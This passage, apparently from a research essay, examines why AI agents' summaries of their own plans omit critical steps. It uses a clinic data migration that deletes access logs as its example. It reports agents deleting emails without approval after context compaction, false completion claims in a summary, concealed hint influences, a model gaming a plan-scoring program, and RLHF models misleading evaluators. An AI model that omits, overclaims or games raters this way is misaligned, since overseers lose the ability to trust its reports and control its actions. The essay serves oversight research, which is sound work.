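People also find it hard to report everything they know how to do. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) tested this with cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching the procedure, then interviewed each one using cognitive task analysis, which draws out the knowledge and decisions behind a task. Three more surgeons went through the same analysis, and the researchers drew up a reference list of 46 steps.

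While teaching, the experts omitted on average 71% of the clinical-knowledge steps on the list (10 of 14), 51% of the action steps (14 of 27) and 73% of the decision steps (3.6 of 5). They explained how to carry out an action step only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% with it. With prompting, they recalled 11 of the 26 steps they had first missed.

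The researchers attribute the omissions to *automated knowledge*. After years of practice, a surgeon performs much of an operation without deliberate attention, and some steps no longer come to mind when she describes it. She cannot report every step, even though she has completely mastered the task.

The study is small, with six surgeons and one procedure, and its figure for decisions is based on a list of five. Some omissions while teaching were probably sensible, because teachers skip what trainees already know. A step that one surgeon does differently could also count as an omission. The interview figures are better evidence, because the interviewer was trying to get a complete account.

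The comparison with AI systems is also imperfect, because the surgeons had no written text of the operation to consult, whereas an agent's plan is written down. The comparison applies to the parts of planning that the agent did not write down, such as the options it passed over or the assumptions it made. An agent asked about these has to report on itself, as the surgeons did.

### Whether models have privileged access to themselves

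The ability at issue is called *privileged access*, which a model has if it can find out things about its own workings more easily than an outsider could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

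The evidence is more favorable when a model explains an answer it has just given. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behavior. The model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. Part of the advantage could come from the model having its reasoning text to refer to, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no such text.

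Models do worse at predicting their own general behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior on nine tests, such as whether a model gives in to pushback or misuses a tool. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behavior just as well as its answers about itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well. Asking in the first person did consistently make models understate their harmful behavior.

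These results are compatible, and a plan summary requires both kinds of self-report. The agent's explanation of why step 17 deletes the logs is about something specific it has just written, so it is probably better than an outsider's. But when the agent tells the manager how it will behave if a check fails on Saturday night, it may only be describing what AI agents generally do, in slightly flattering terms.

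Training can improve self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations predicted it more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a model can report its real reasons for a step.

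Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, review both experiments and note simpler explanations for them. Binder's model may have run through the hypothetical case and reported the outcome, and Plunkett's models may have reported stored facts about themselves without observing anything as they decided. Neither explanation would matter much to a practice manager if the reports were right. The bigger problem is that an ordinary agent has had no such training for the plan at hand. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training a model on its own record taught it narrow self-predictions that did not transfer broadly, and also changed the behavior it was predicting.

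In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Singh and colleagues suspected that models making such reports detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, and four open models often mistook this for an injection. They could not run the test on Lindsey's models, which are not available outside Anthropic.

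Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on plans, because it concerns what a model intended. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and on the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer evidently depended on some trace of its earlier state as well as the text. Because the injection had made that trace false, the model claimed an intention it had never had.

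### The part of a model's processing that it can put into words

A study of Claude models suggests why a model might have only partial access to its own internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains for general readers, identifies, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. These patterns represent what the model is ready to talk about. They account for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variation in the model's internal representation of a concept, but the model's reports depend on them. The researchers asked a model to think of an item, such as a sport, and before it replied, they swapped part of its representation of that item for the corresponding part of another item's. When they swapped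 the part made up of these patterns, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

In a further test, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, so it was using the width, but no number appeared among the reportable patterns. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared among those patterns and the model gave the right count, which was 46 characters for one passage. Like the surgeons, the model used information that it did not have ready to report until it was asked.

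It is unclear how much of an agent's planning is unreportable, like the line widths. When a model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the reportable part already contained the word it planned to end on. But the researchers say they cannot predict which tasks will use the reportable part, and they do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in it. Their method also handles one word at a time, so it could miss an idea that takes a sentence to express.

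### Reasoning that omits what drove the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which puts some of their reasons into text like the rest of the plan but can leave others out. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it in their reasoning. For some kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did so as little as 25% of the time.

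Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, extended the method to 12 open models. The hints pointed to wrong answers, with one kind citing a professor's opinion and another supplying information the model was not supposed to have. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer shown to the user separately for words connected with the hint.

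| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Only the last row supports the idea that a model cannot report what influenced it. In the 55.4% of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint, the model wrote down the influence and then left it out of its answer, which makes the omission a selection error. The answers mentioned the hint in only 37% of the cases where the reasoning did. The share of reasoning-only cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

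Word searches are a crude measure. Some of Young's terms, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear for other reasons, and the search would miss paraphrases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Nobody had asked these models to say what influenced them, so leaving a hint out of the answer to a multiple-choice question is not always a fault. It would be a fault in a plan summary if the hint were a vendor's recommendation that had led the agent to give the vendor an account. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases without planted hints in which a model's reasoning omitted important parts of its decision.

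Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on *informed oversight*, in which an overseer knows everything that the system "knew" when it produced an output and correctly judges whether to endorse it. Here, "knew" covers any factor that one could in principle predict from the system or its training. This includes factors that the system cannot put into words but that a researcher could detect in its internal activity, similar to a person's unconscious biases.

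By this standard, an agent's summary could be honest and as complete as the agent can make it, and still omit information the overseer needs. DeepMind's example is close to the clinic's situation. An overseer asks a system to describe the main side effects of its plan, and the system either answers honestly or decides to hide them. The definition also allows a third possibility, in which some part of the system registers a side effect that the system cannot state, and the system truthfully reports that it is aware of none.

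### Steps and consequences that the planner never had

Sometimes the planner does not have the full text of its plan. Agents often divide a large job among subagents, each of which works in its own context window and returns a result. If the clinic's agent had a subagent write the steps for clearing out the old server, the agent might receive only a line saying that the cleanup takes nine steps. Unless it opened the subagent's file, it could not report that one step deletes the access logs.

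*Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, reports that critical information can be lost between an agent and its subagents. A subagent that fails to find a source may return an answer without mentioning the failure. Instructing subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains. Even when a subagent passes information on, the main agent may reject it. In one case, a subagent dated a novel to 2016, but the main agent overruled it because its own date for the book was 2022.

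A main agent can also fail to pass information to its subagents. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build other AI agents, a main agent delegated the coding. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), it never passed on a detail that the subagent needed. This is a lower bound because it excludes details that arrived after the subagent had written the code. Most of the cases were in compliance review, where the affected builds had an average score of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others. In the clinic's case, the subagent that wrote step 17 may not have been told that the server belonged to a medical practice. If so, it would have had no reason to treat the access logs differently from other old files or to send back a warning.

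A plan can also have consequences that no part of the system has worked out. DeepMind's document excludes these from informed oversight and classes them as mistakes. It gives the example of a system that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties. Knowing more about the plan would not reveal such consequences, because the plan does not contain that information.

The agent could probably work out some consequences of this kind in the clinic's plan but not others. If someone asked what the clinic loses, the agent could probably answer that the clinic will be unable to investigate past snooping once the logs are gone, so leaving this out would be a selection error by the question test. The agent could not know that a patient complained last week about a receptionist reading her file, because nobody told it. Only the manager can connect that complaint with step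 17, and only if the summary mentions the logs.

### What agents lose when they summarize for themselves

Compaction is the most common way for an agent to lose material it once had. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that after compaction, the model no longer receives anything the summary left out. Compaction summaries are also useful evidence about self-summaries in general. The agent writes them for its own continued work, with no outside reader to persuade, so their errors show what goes wrong when it has nothing to gain by making its work look good.

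The summaries work well for continuing a task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's results, and forced compaction at different points. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold. No alternative method did better than having the agent write its own summary. Salle and colleagues attribute much of this to the agents' files, which stay on disk where the agents can reread them.

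Summaries preserved rules less well, because the rules existed only in the conversation. In one set of tasks, agents were told to rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were gone. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Another AI model judged whether each rule was present, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern.

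In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. When prompted to continue afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing instruction was not the only cause.

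In the larger tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Most of those tests used histories written by another system, which makes them closer to tests of document summarization. In one test, the same model wrote both the history and the summary, yet only 8.4% of the instructions survived. On one set of histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew toward 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so the drop could mean either that the model read longer histories less well or that the summaries had less room for each detail.

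The summaries keep what the agent is trying to do and drop what limits it. This would look like selective omission to an outsider, but the summaries had no audience to persuade. Wang and colleagues point to a simpler cause, that compaction prioritizes continuing the task. If plan summaries written for human readers omit restrictions at about the same rate, the omissions alone would be weak evidence that the agent is trying to win approval.

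False statements also appear in summaries that agents don't write for people. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a script that sent queries to an outside service. The first two results appeared on the screen, but the script ran too long and the system stopped it before it had saved them. Claude Code's summary recorded both queries as completed, with their results. A later session, running a different version of the model, accepted this record, and so did a separate chat session in which the user mentioned it. The output file contained 11 attempts, all of them failures. This was one user's experience with one main case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Agents also make false claims in the work reports they write for people, and this case shows that a wish to impress the reader need not be the cause.

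Compaction also affects explanations. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that a prose summary reduces an agent's reasoning to a narrative, so the agent can no longer review how it reached a decision. Salle and colleagues found that deleting the written reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

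Suppose the clinic's manager had told the agent early in the conversation not to delete anything she had not seen, and compaction dropped the instruction before the agent wrote its plan. The agent would have the full text of step 17 and could answer questions about it and give a sensible reason for it. But it would not know that the step violated her instruction, which made it the most important step to report.

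### Whether the written plan is enough

A defender of the second premise could reply that most of this is irrelevant because the manager is approving a written plan. An agent needs only the text of its 40-step plan to report that step 17 deletes the access logs, even if it can't explain how that step got there.

This reply is right about anything the plan states outright. A plan of 40 steps is short enough for a frontier model to read reliably, so if the deletion is in the text and the summary omits it, the cause is very probably selection. Developers can also remove most of the ways a planner loses the text by having it reopen the plan file before it writes the summary, requiring subagents to return their steps in full, and keeping the user's instructions in a separate record. Wang and colleagues tried keeping such a record, and over 90% of the instructions survived.

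But the reply removes the planner's advantage, because any other system with the plan file has the same text. If the text is all that matters, having written the plan gives no reason to expect the planner to make fewer errors of reading or selection than any other summarizer of a 40-step document. The premise was meant to set self-summaries apart, and it can do so only if the planner knows something about the plan that the file does not contain.

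The manager needs some of that knowledge too. The file does not show whether the agent considered exporting the logs, how likely it thinks a failed check is, or which steps it is least sure of. These matter when she decides whether to approve the plan or ask for changes, but they are the things we have the least evidence a planner can report reliably. A summary that explained them might also be hard to follow for a reader who lacks the planner's concepts. Nobody expects a system to know the unstated reasons behind someone else's plan, but the manager will take its fluent explanation of its own plan as a report of what happened.

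One remedy is to have the agent write down, as it plans, the alternatives it considered for each step and the result it expects. Once these are in the text, the agent can report them and another system can check them. The notes would be more reliable than reasons supplied afterwards, because the agent would not have to reconstruct them. They could still omit influences that never appeared in the agent's reasoning, such as the hint in about one in eight of Young's cases.

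## Why a planner leaves things out of its own summary

Suppose the clinic's agent has all 40 steps in its context window and would answer correctly if the manager asked what happens to the access logs. Leaving the logs out of the summary is then a selection error, and the third premise holds in its narrow sense. That says little about why. At least four causes could produce the same four sentences:

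- The summary is too short to cover every step.
- The planner ranks steps by a standard of importance that differs from the clinic's.
- The planner misjudges what the manager already knows or needs to know.
- Training has rewarded summaries that people approve, and deleted logs make approval less likely.

In the first three cases, the planner gains nothing by keeping the manager uninformed, and better instructions could fix the summary. In the fourth, the planner benefits from the omission, so better instructions may not be enough.

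### Limited length

At about three steps per sentence, the four-sentence summary covers 12 of the 40 steps. The summary's length determines how far down the planner's list it goes, and the planner's ranking determines where the logs are on that list. Reaching the logs would take seven sentences if they ranked 20th and 13 if they ranked 38th, and with a 13-sentence summary the manager might as well read the plan.

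If the planner picked steps at random, the logs would have a 30% chance of appearing in a four-sentence summary and a 60% chance in an eight-sentence one. So length can explain why a summary omits something, but rarely why it omits a particular step. Developers can also reserve one sentence for whatever the plan deletes permanently, so that those deletions don't compete with other steps for space. That sentence takes a few seconds to read.

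### Ranking by the planner's own values

Research on *strategy summarization* offers a precise example of a ranking rule. The field produces short accounts of how an agent behaves, so that people can judge its abilities without watching it for hours. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarized agents that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man by trial and reward. Such an agent has a *Q-value* for every action *a* in every situation *s*, which is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action and then plays on as usual. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

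importance(*s*) = highest Q(*s*, *a*) − lowest Q(*s*, *a*)

A driver's choice between two turns is unimportant if both routes take about the same time. The choice at a highway exit is important because missing the exit adds much more time. The program goes through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments so far, each with a clip of the play around it. When it finds a moment more important than one of the five, it replaces the least important one.

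Forty people then saw clips of two players and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with these summaries as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. Ranking by the agent's own values worked well there, probably because the agent's rewards were the game's points, which the people also wanted.

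The clinic and its planner may value different things. Suppose one step chooses a database format, and the clinic and the planner each score two of the steps by the same rule. The scores are hypothetical.

| Step | Importance to the planner | Importance to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the database format | 40 | 5 |
| Delete the old access logs | 1 | 50 |

The planner gives the choice of format a high score because the wrong format would make most of the later steps fail, although the clinic would face only a few hours' delay while the agent started again. It scores the choice to delete or keep the logs at 1 because that choice makes almost no difference to whether the records arrive, but deleting the logs could remove the clinic's only means of investigating a complaint. A summary with room for one of the two steps would describe the format and omit the logs. This omission would not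 be an attempt to hide anything, because the planner judges what matters only by these scores.

This is a problem for the approval check, which exists in case the planner's values differ from the person's. If their values matched, the planner's ranking would put the right steps in the summary, but the planner would probably also have exported the logs. When their values differ, the manager most needs to see the step, but the ranking is least likely to include it.

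Amir and Amir recognize part of this problem. They warn that a weak agent may not recognize situations people consider important, and they propose combining the importance scores of several agents. In the clinic's example, a weighted average of the two columns would rank the logs above the format only if the clinic's scores had more than about 46% of the weight. Combining the scores of several planners would not help if they all valued disk space over access logs.

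The rule has other faults that would carry over to plans. It compares the best action with the worst, and Amir and Amir note that this makes little sense when an agent has many possible actions and would never consider the worst. Almost every step of a data migration has some disastrous alternative, such as erasing the records, so almost every step could look important. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the measure to a small Pac-Man game and found that it picked out moments when Pac-Man was right beside a piece of food. The choice between eating it and walking away matters a lot, but few people would want it explained. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), summaries built this way can also make two agents look similar even when their overall abilities differ greatly, because the agents may act alike in the few situations that both rank highest. Two migration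 plans could likewise have identical summaries and differ only in what they do to the logs.

Amir and Amir also tried a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important moments that are unlike the rest. It improved people's choices when the two players were closest in ability but made no significant difference for the easier pairs. In a summary where three sentences concern copying records, such a rule would help the manager by favoring the logs, because they are a different subject.

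Readers may not notice when the ranking leaves out something they need. When people compared the medium player with the best one, the importance-based clips made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may have found a short summary sufficient because they did not know what it left out.

A text summary also involves a ranking, even without explicit scores. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model summarize descriptions of an agent's play. They generated ten drafts, placed them in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and kept the draft fifth closest to the center, because drafts nearer the center tend to be more general and those further out more specific. This is a sensible compromise, but it would probably leave out something unusual that only one draft mentioned.

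Even similar models disagree about importance without a written standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two frontier models graded the importance of a set of clinical details, and their agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, a pair of models reached 0.662. That pair was different and graded more details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement, but a clinician outside the study later applied the same rubric and gave exactly the same grades on 9 of 12 findings. The clinic could write a two-line rubric saying that permanent deletions and outside access always count as critical. This is close to the view in *Summarizing agent strategies*, by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, which describes summarization as a collaboration between agents and people.

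### What the planner takes the reader to know

A good summary leaves out what its reader already knows, so the planner needs some estimate of the reader's knowledge. One line of planning research makes this estimate explicit. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts with the planner's and the person's descriptions of the same task. Each lists the starting situation, the goal, and every action's requirements, effects and cost. A plan can be optimal (have the lowest total cost) in the planner's description and look wasteful in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's description. It is *complete* if the corrections make the plan optimal in that description, and the shortest complete explanation is the *minimally complete explanation*.

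Their example is a warehouse-style robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem sees no point in tucking. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The robot doesn't need to mention the torso, because once the person knows about the arm, they no longer have a better plan in mind.

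The clinic manager might wonder why the move has to take a whole weekend during which nobody can edit records. Telling her that the transfer software cannot copy records while staff are changing them would be enough to make the weekend plan look like the best available. She also doesn't know that clearing the old server deletes the access logs. If she were told this, the plan would no longer look best to her, because she would immediately think of a better one that exports the logs first.

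A minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes a plan look optimal, never includes a fact whose only effect is to make the plan look worse than its alternatives. Without that fact, the explanation would be shorter and the plan would still look optimal. The planner would therefore omit the logs even if its only aim were to justify its plan as briefly as possible.

Chakraborti and colleagues knew that such explanations are fragile. If the person later learns that the robot must crouch before moving, but doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, she will think the plan lacks a crouching step. To prevent this, they propose a longer explanation that keeps the plan optimal whatever else she learns about the planner's description. For the robot, the explanation must include both that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires crouching.

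In the clinic, the stronger standard would require the planner to disclose that its plan deletes the logs. The manager wants to keep them, a goal the planner lacks, so the plan would look like a failure if she discovered the deletion, and the longer explanation would have to address this in advance. Because the method corrects only the person's description, the planner could only tell her that keeping the logs is not part of the job. This is a poor justification, but it gives her the warning she needs, provided she can object. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an application that lets the person object. In a firefighting exercise, the system explains that a fire chief has to be notified before rescuers or large engines go out. The commander accepts this for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and the system makes a new plan that follows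 the corrected rules.

The longer explanations contain more corrections and take more time to find. In tests on a standard block-stacking puzzle, where the person's description had ten errors, the shortest explanations needed two or three corrections and the longer ones three to five. Finding the longer ones took between 5 and 18 minutes, compared with at most about 2 minutes for the shortest. Short explanations can also be defended on the grounds that doctors explain less to patients than to colleagues, and usually nobody minds. Still, Sreedharan and colleagues write that an agent that relies on minimal explanations could be said to engage in "lies by omission", because it may be using the person's false beliefs to keep the explanation short.

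A planner can also be wrong about the reader. It might assume a practice manager knows, as an IT manager might, that old logs do not survive a change of system. It would then leave out the deletion, as it leaves out the clinic's address, because it thinks the manager already knows. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the planner has the person's full description, which they acknowledge is a simplification. An agent that has exchanged only a few messages with the manager is mostly guessing what the manager knows.

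Sometimes the reader lacks the concepts the planner uses, so no short statement would inform her. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture of it. The system's internal prediction reflects the theft, but people see only the picture. If developers train the system to answer questions, using cases where people know the right answer, it could learn to translate its internal predictions into human terms. It could equally learn to give whatever answer a person looking at the picture would believe, and it would score the same in training. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that, in practice, modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human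 vocabulary. Deleted logs are easy to describe, so the clinic's manager does not have this problem. But when a planner could not have put an item into words for its reader, leaving it out is not a selection error.

### Why silence should give a planner away

An argument that economists call unraveling suggests that a planner that does try to win approval should find it hard to hide anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of it in 1981. A seller knows the quality of a product and wants buyers to think highly of it. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot lie. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 0.5, every seller above 0.5 would gain by revealing its quality. The remaining silent sellers would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would reveal theirs too.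 This would continue until only the worst seller had no reason to speak.

Here the planner is the seller, and quality is how well its plan serves the clinic. If the argument applied, the manager could take a summary that didn't mention outside access as a sign that the vendor keeps its account, and the planner would gain nothing by leaving it out. But the argument holds only if the reader knows that the sender has the information, can verify what the sender claims, and treats omissions with suspicion, and if disclosure is free for the sender.

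Ronald Dye relaxed the first condition in 1985 by considering a sender who may have nothing to disclose. Let the sender know the quality with probability *q*, and suppose that a sender who doesn't know it cannot prove its ignorance. Informed senders with low quality can then hide among the ignorant. An informed sender stays silent if quality is below some threshold *t*, and at the threshold it must gain exactly as much from silence as from speaking. So *t* has to equal the average quality of all silent senders:

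*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q* × *t* × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *t*]

The first term in the numerator is for ignorant senders, whose average quality is ½. The second is for informed senders who hide, whose average is *t*/2. The equation rearranges to *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0. With *r* = √(1 − *q*), the solution is *t* = *r*/(1 + *r*). The chance that a sender is silent is *r*, and the share of silent senders who are hiding something is 1 − *r*.

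| Chance that the sender knows (*q*) | Hides quality below | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A sender that is more likely to know its quality hides a smaller range of it. A planner that everyone knew to have complete knowledge of its plan would hide almost nothing, so the second premise is reassuring. At *q* = 0.9, silence is less common than at *q* = 0.5, but the last column shows that it is more than twice as likely to conceal something. Any real doubt about whether planners know their own plans also makes it easier for a planner to hide things. If agents do lose track of steps that subagents wrote, or drop instructions during compaction, the manager cannot tell a planner that is hiding something from one that has forgotten it.

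The other conditions fail more obviously for plan summaries. A manager who has no time to read the plan won't verify claims about it. A four-sentence summary has to leave out most of the 40 steps, so the omission of any one of them means little. Buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's examples also know which quality the seller hasn't disclosed, but a practice manager who has never heard of access logs cannot be suspicious that the summary doesn't mention them. A fixed form with lines for permanent deletions and outside access would fix much of this, since a blank line on a form is easy to notice.

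In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people are suspicious enough when information is withheld. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number and either reported it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, nearly every sender should report, but senders reported favorable numbers and withheld less favorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Repeated feedback brought receivers closer to the skepticism that the theory requires.

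Suppose a planner certainly knows its plan, and a credulous share *n* of readers assume that whatever it leaves out is of average quality, 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. The planner then hides quality below *n*/(1 + *n*). If half of readers are credulous, that threshold is 0.33. It is 0.24 when all readers are skeptical but think there is a 10% chance that the planner doesn't know its plan, so readers' habits can matter more than the planner's knowledge. The players who became more skeptical got feedback over many rounds, whereas a practice manager may approve one migration in ten years and never learn what the summary left out.

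This theory applies only to a planner whose choice of what to include favors approval, not to one that leaves out the logs because they score 1 out of 40. A manager who read bad intent into the second planner's omission would be mistaken.

### What training rewards

A planner could learn to leave things out of its summaries without reasoning about what to disclose. Developers commonly train language models on ratings from people, or from another model that stands in for them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the rater reads an agent's report without inspecting the work, a report that mentions a failed test will tend to score lower than one that doesn't, and a report that admits to skipping a step will tend to score lower than one that claims to have done it. Over many rounds, this could teach a model to omit bad news and to overclaim, even if nobody wanted either and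 no instruction mentioned them. A plan summary describes work that hasn't been done yet, but the same pressure would favor promises such as "checks every copied record" over an account of the steps that might go wrong.

A planner's incentive to leave something out depends on how often the rater notices omissions. Suppose that mentioning the logs lowers the rating by an amount *c*, and that omitting them brings a penalty *d* if the rater notices, which happens with probability *p*. Including the logs gives a higher expected rating only if *p* × *d* is greater than *c*. The value of *p* may be low, and raters are less likely to notice an omission than a false statement. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for an error in one of them. The judges also had the transcript of the consultation. Depending on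 the design, they scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

Judges do better when they check each fact in turn, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had omissions. Taking that as *p*, the penalty for omitting an item would have to be at least 2.7 times the loss from mentioning it. These judges had the transcript. A rater who sees only the summary can't notice a missing step, so *p* is close to zero and no penalty is large enough. False statements are easier to catch, so training against such judges might well make summaries more accurate but less complete.

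In *Win by Silence*, Manchuliantsau (2026) found that a program that scores business plans creates an explicit incentive to leave things out. The program works backwards from the value of the final goal. At each stage, it multiplies the value of everything that follows by the stage's chance of success and subtracts the stage's cost. For example, if a plan has three stages that each cost 5 and succeed 80% of the time, and the final goal is worth 100, the value before the last stage is 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. The value before the middle stage is 55, and at the start it is 39. If the written plan omits the middle stage and connects the first directly to the last, the score rises from 39 to 55 because the program no longer counts the middle stage's cost or risk, even though the work still has to be done.

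All 26 plans in the test contained at least one stage whose deletion raised the score, although 30 of the 57 possible deletions lowered it. Manchuliantsau then asked a language model to revise the plans for a higher score. The instructions allowed it to add, merge or remove stages but did not mention the loophole. For 21 of the 26 plans, the model produced a version that scored higher than the original and claimed progress that no stage accounted for. An AI judge that compared each full plan with its shortened version rated the full plan more complete but preferred the shortened one in all 26 pairs.

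Under a changed scoring rule, the program refused to score a plan with a gap and listed what was missing. The model then closed the gap in its next revision 47 times out of 54. The number of plans that improved without leaving gaps rose from 1 to 13 out of 26, though the model still found improvements that relied on gaps in 17. The study has one author, one scoring program and one family of judges. The model revised its plans through repeated prompting, without training, so the study shows that the incentive exists and that a model will follow it, but not that training would make the habit permanent.

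The best evidence about training itself is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. It examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. After this training, models were better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes per item, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, which amounts to selective omission. The study tested answers and programs, though, and plan summaries may not respond to training in the same way.

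There is also evidence against training as the main explanation. Compaction summaries lose users' restrictions even though no reader has to approve the summaries, so something else causes at least some omissions that look self-serving. Some raters also notice omissions better than the AI judges did. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so ratings from careful people who have the source might discourage omission. Training on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, also rewards the work rather than the account of it. Studies that compare agents' work reports with their action logs do find omissions and overclaims, but their frequency alone cannot show that ratings caused them.

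### Telling the causes apart

Each cause calls for a different remedy, so it helps to know which one led the planner to leave out the logs. For each cause, one change to the clinic's request should make the logs appear in the summary.

| Cause | Change that should make the logs appear |
|---|---|
| Limited length | Allow eight sentences instead of four |
| Different ranking | Give the planner the clinic's priorities, at the same length |
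| Wrong estimate of the reader | Describe the manager's knowledge more accurately |
| Reward for approval | Rewrite step 17 so that it saves the logs instead of deleting them |

If the changes mention logs, they become hints. "The clinic cares most about anything it cannot undo" fairly states the clinic's priorities, and "the manager has never moved data between systems" fairly describes the reader. Both are better than asking the planner to rate the importance of each step, because models' ratings correlate only weakly with what they include in summaries.

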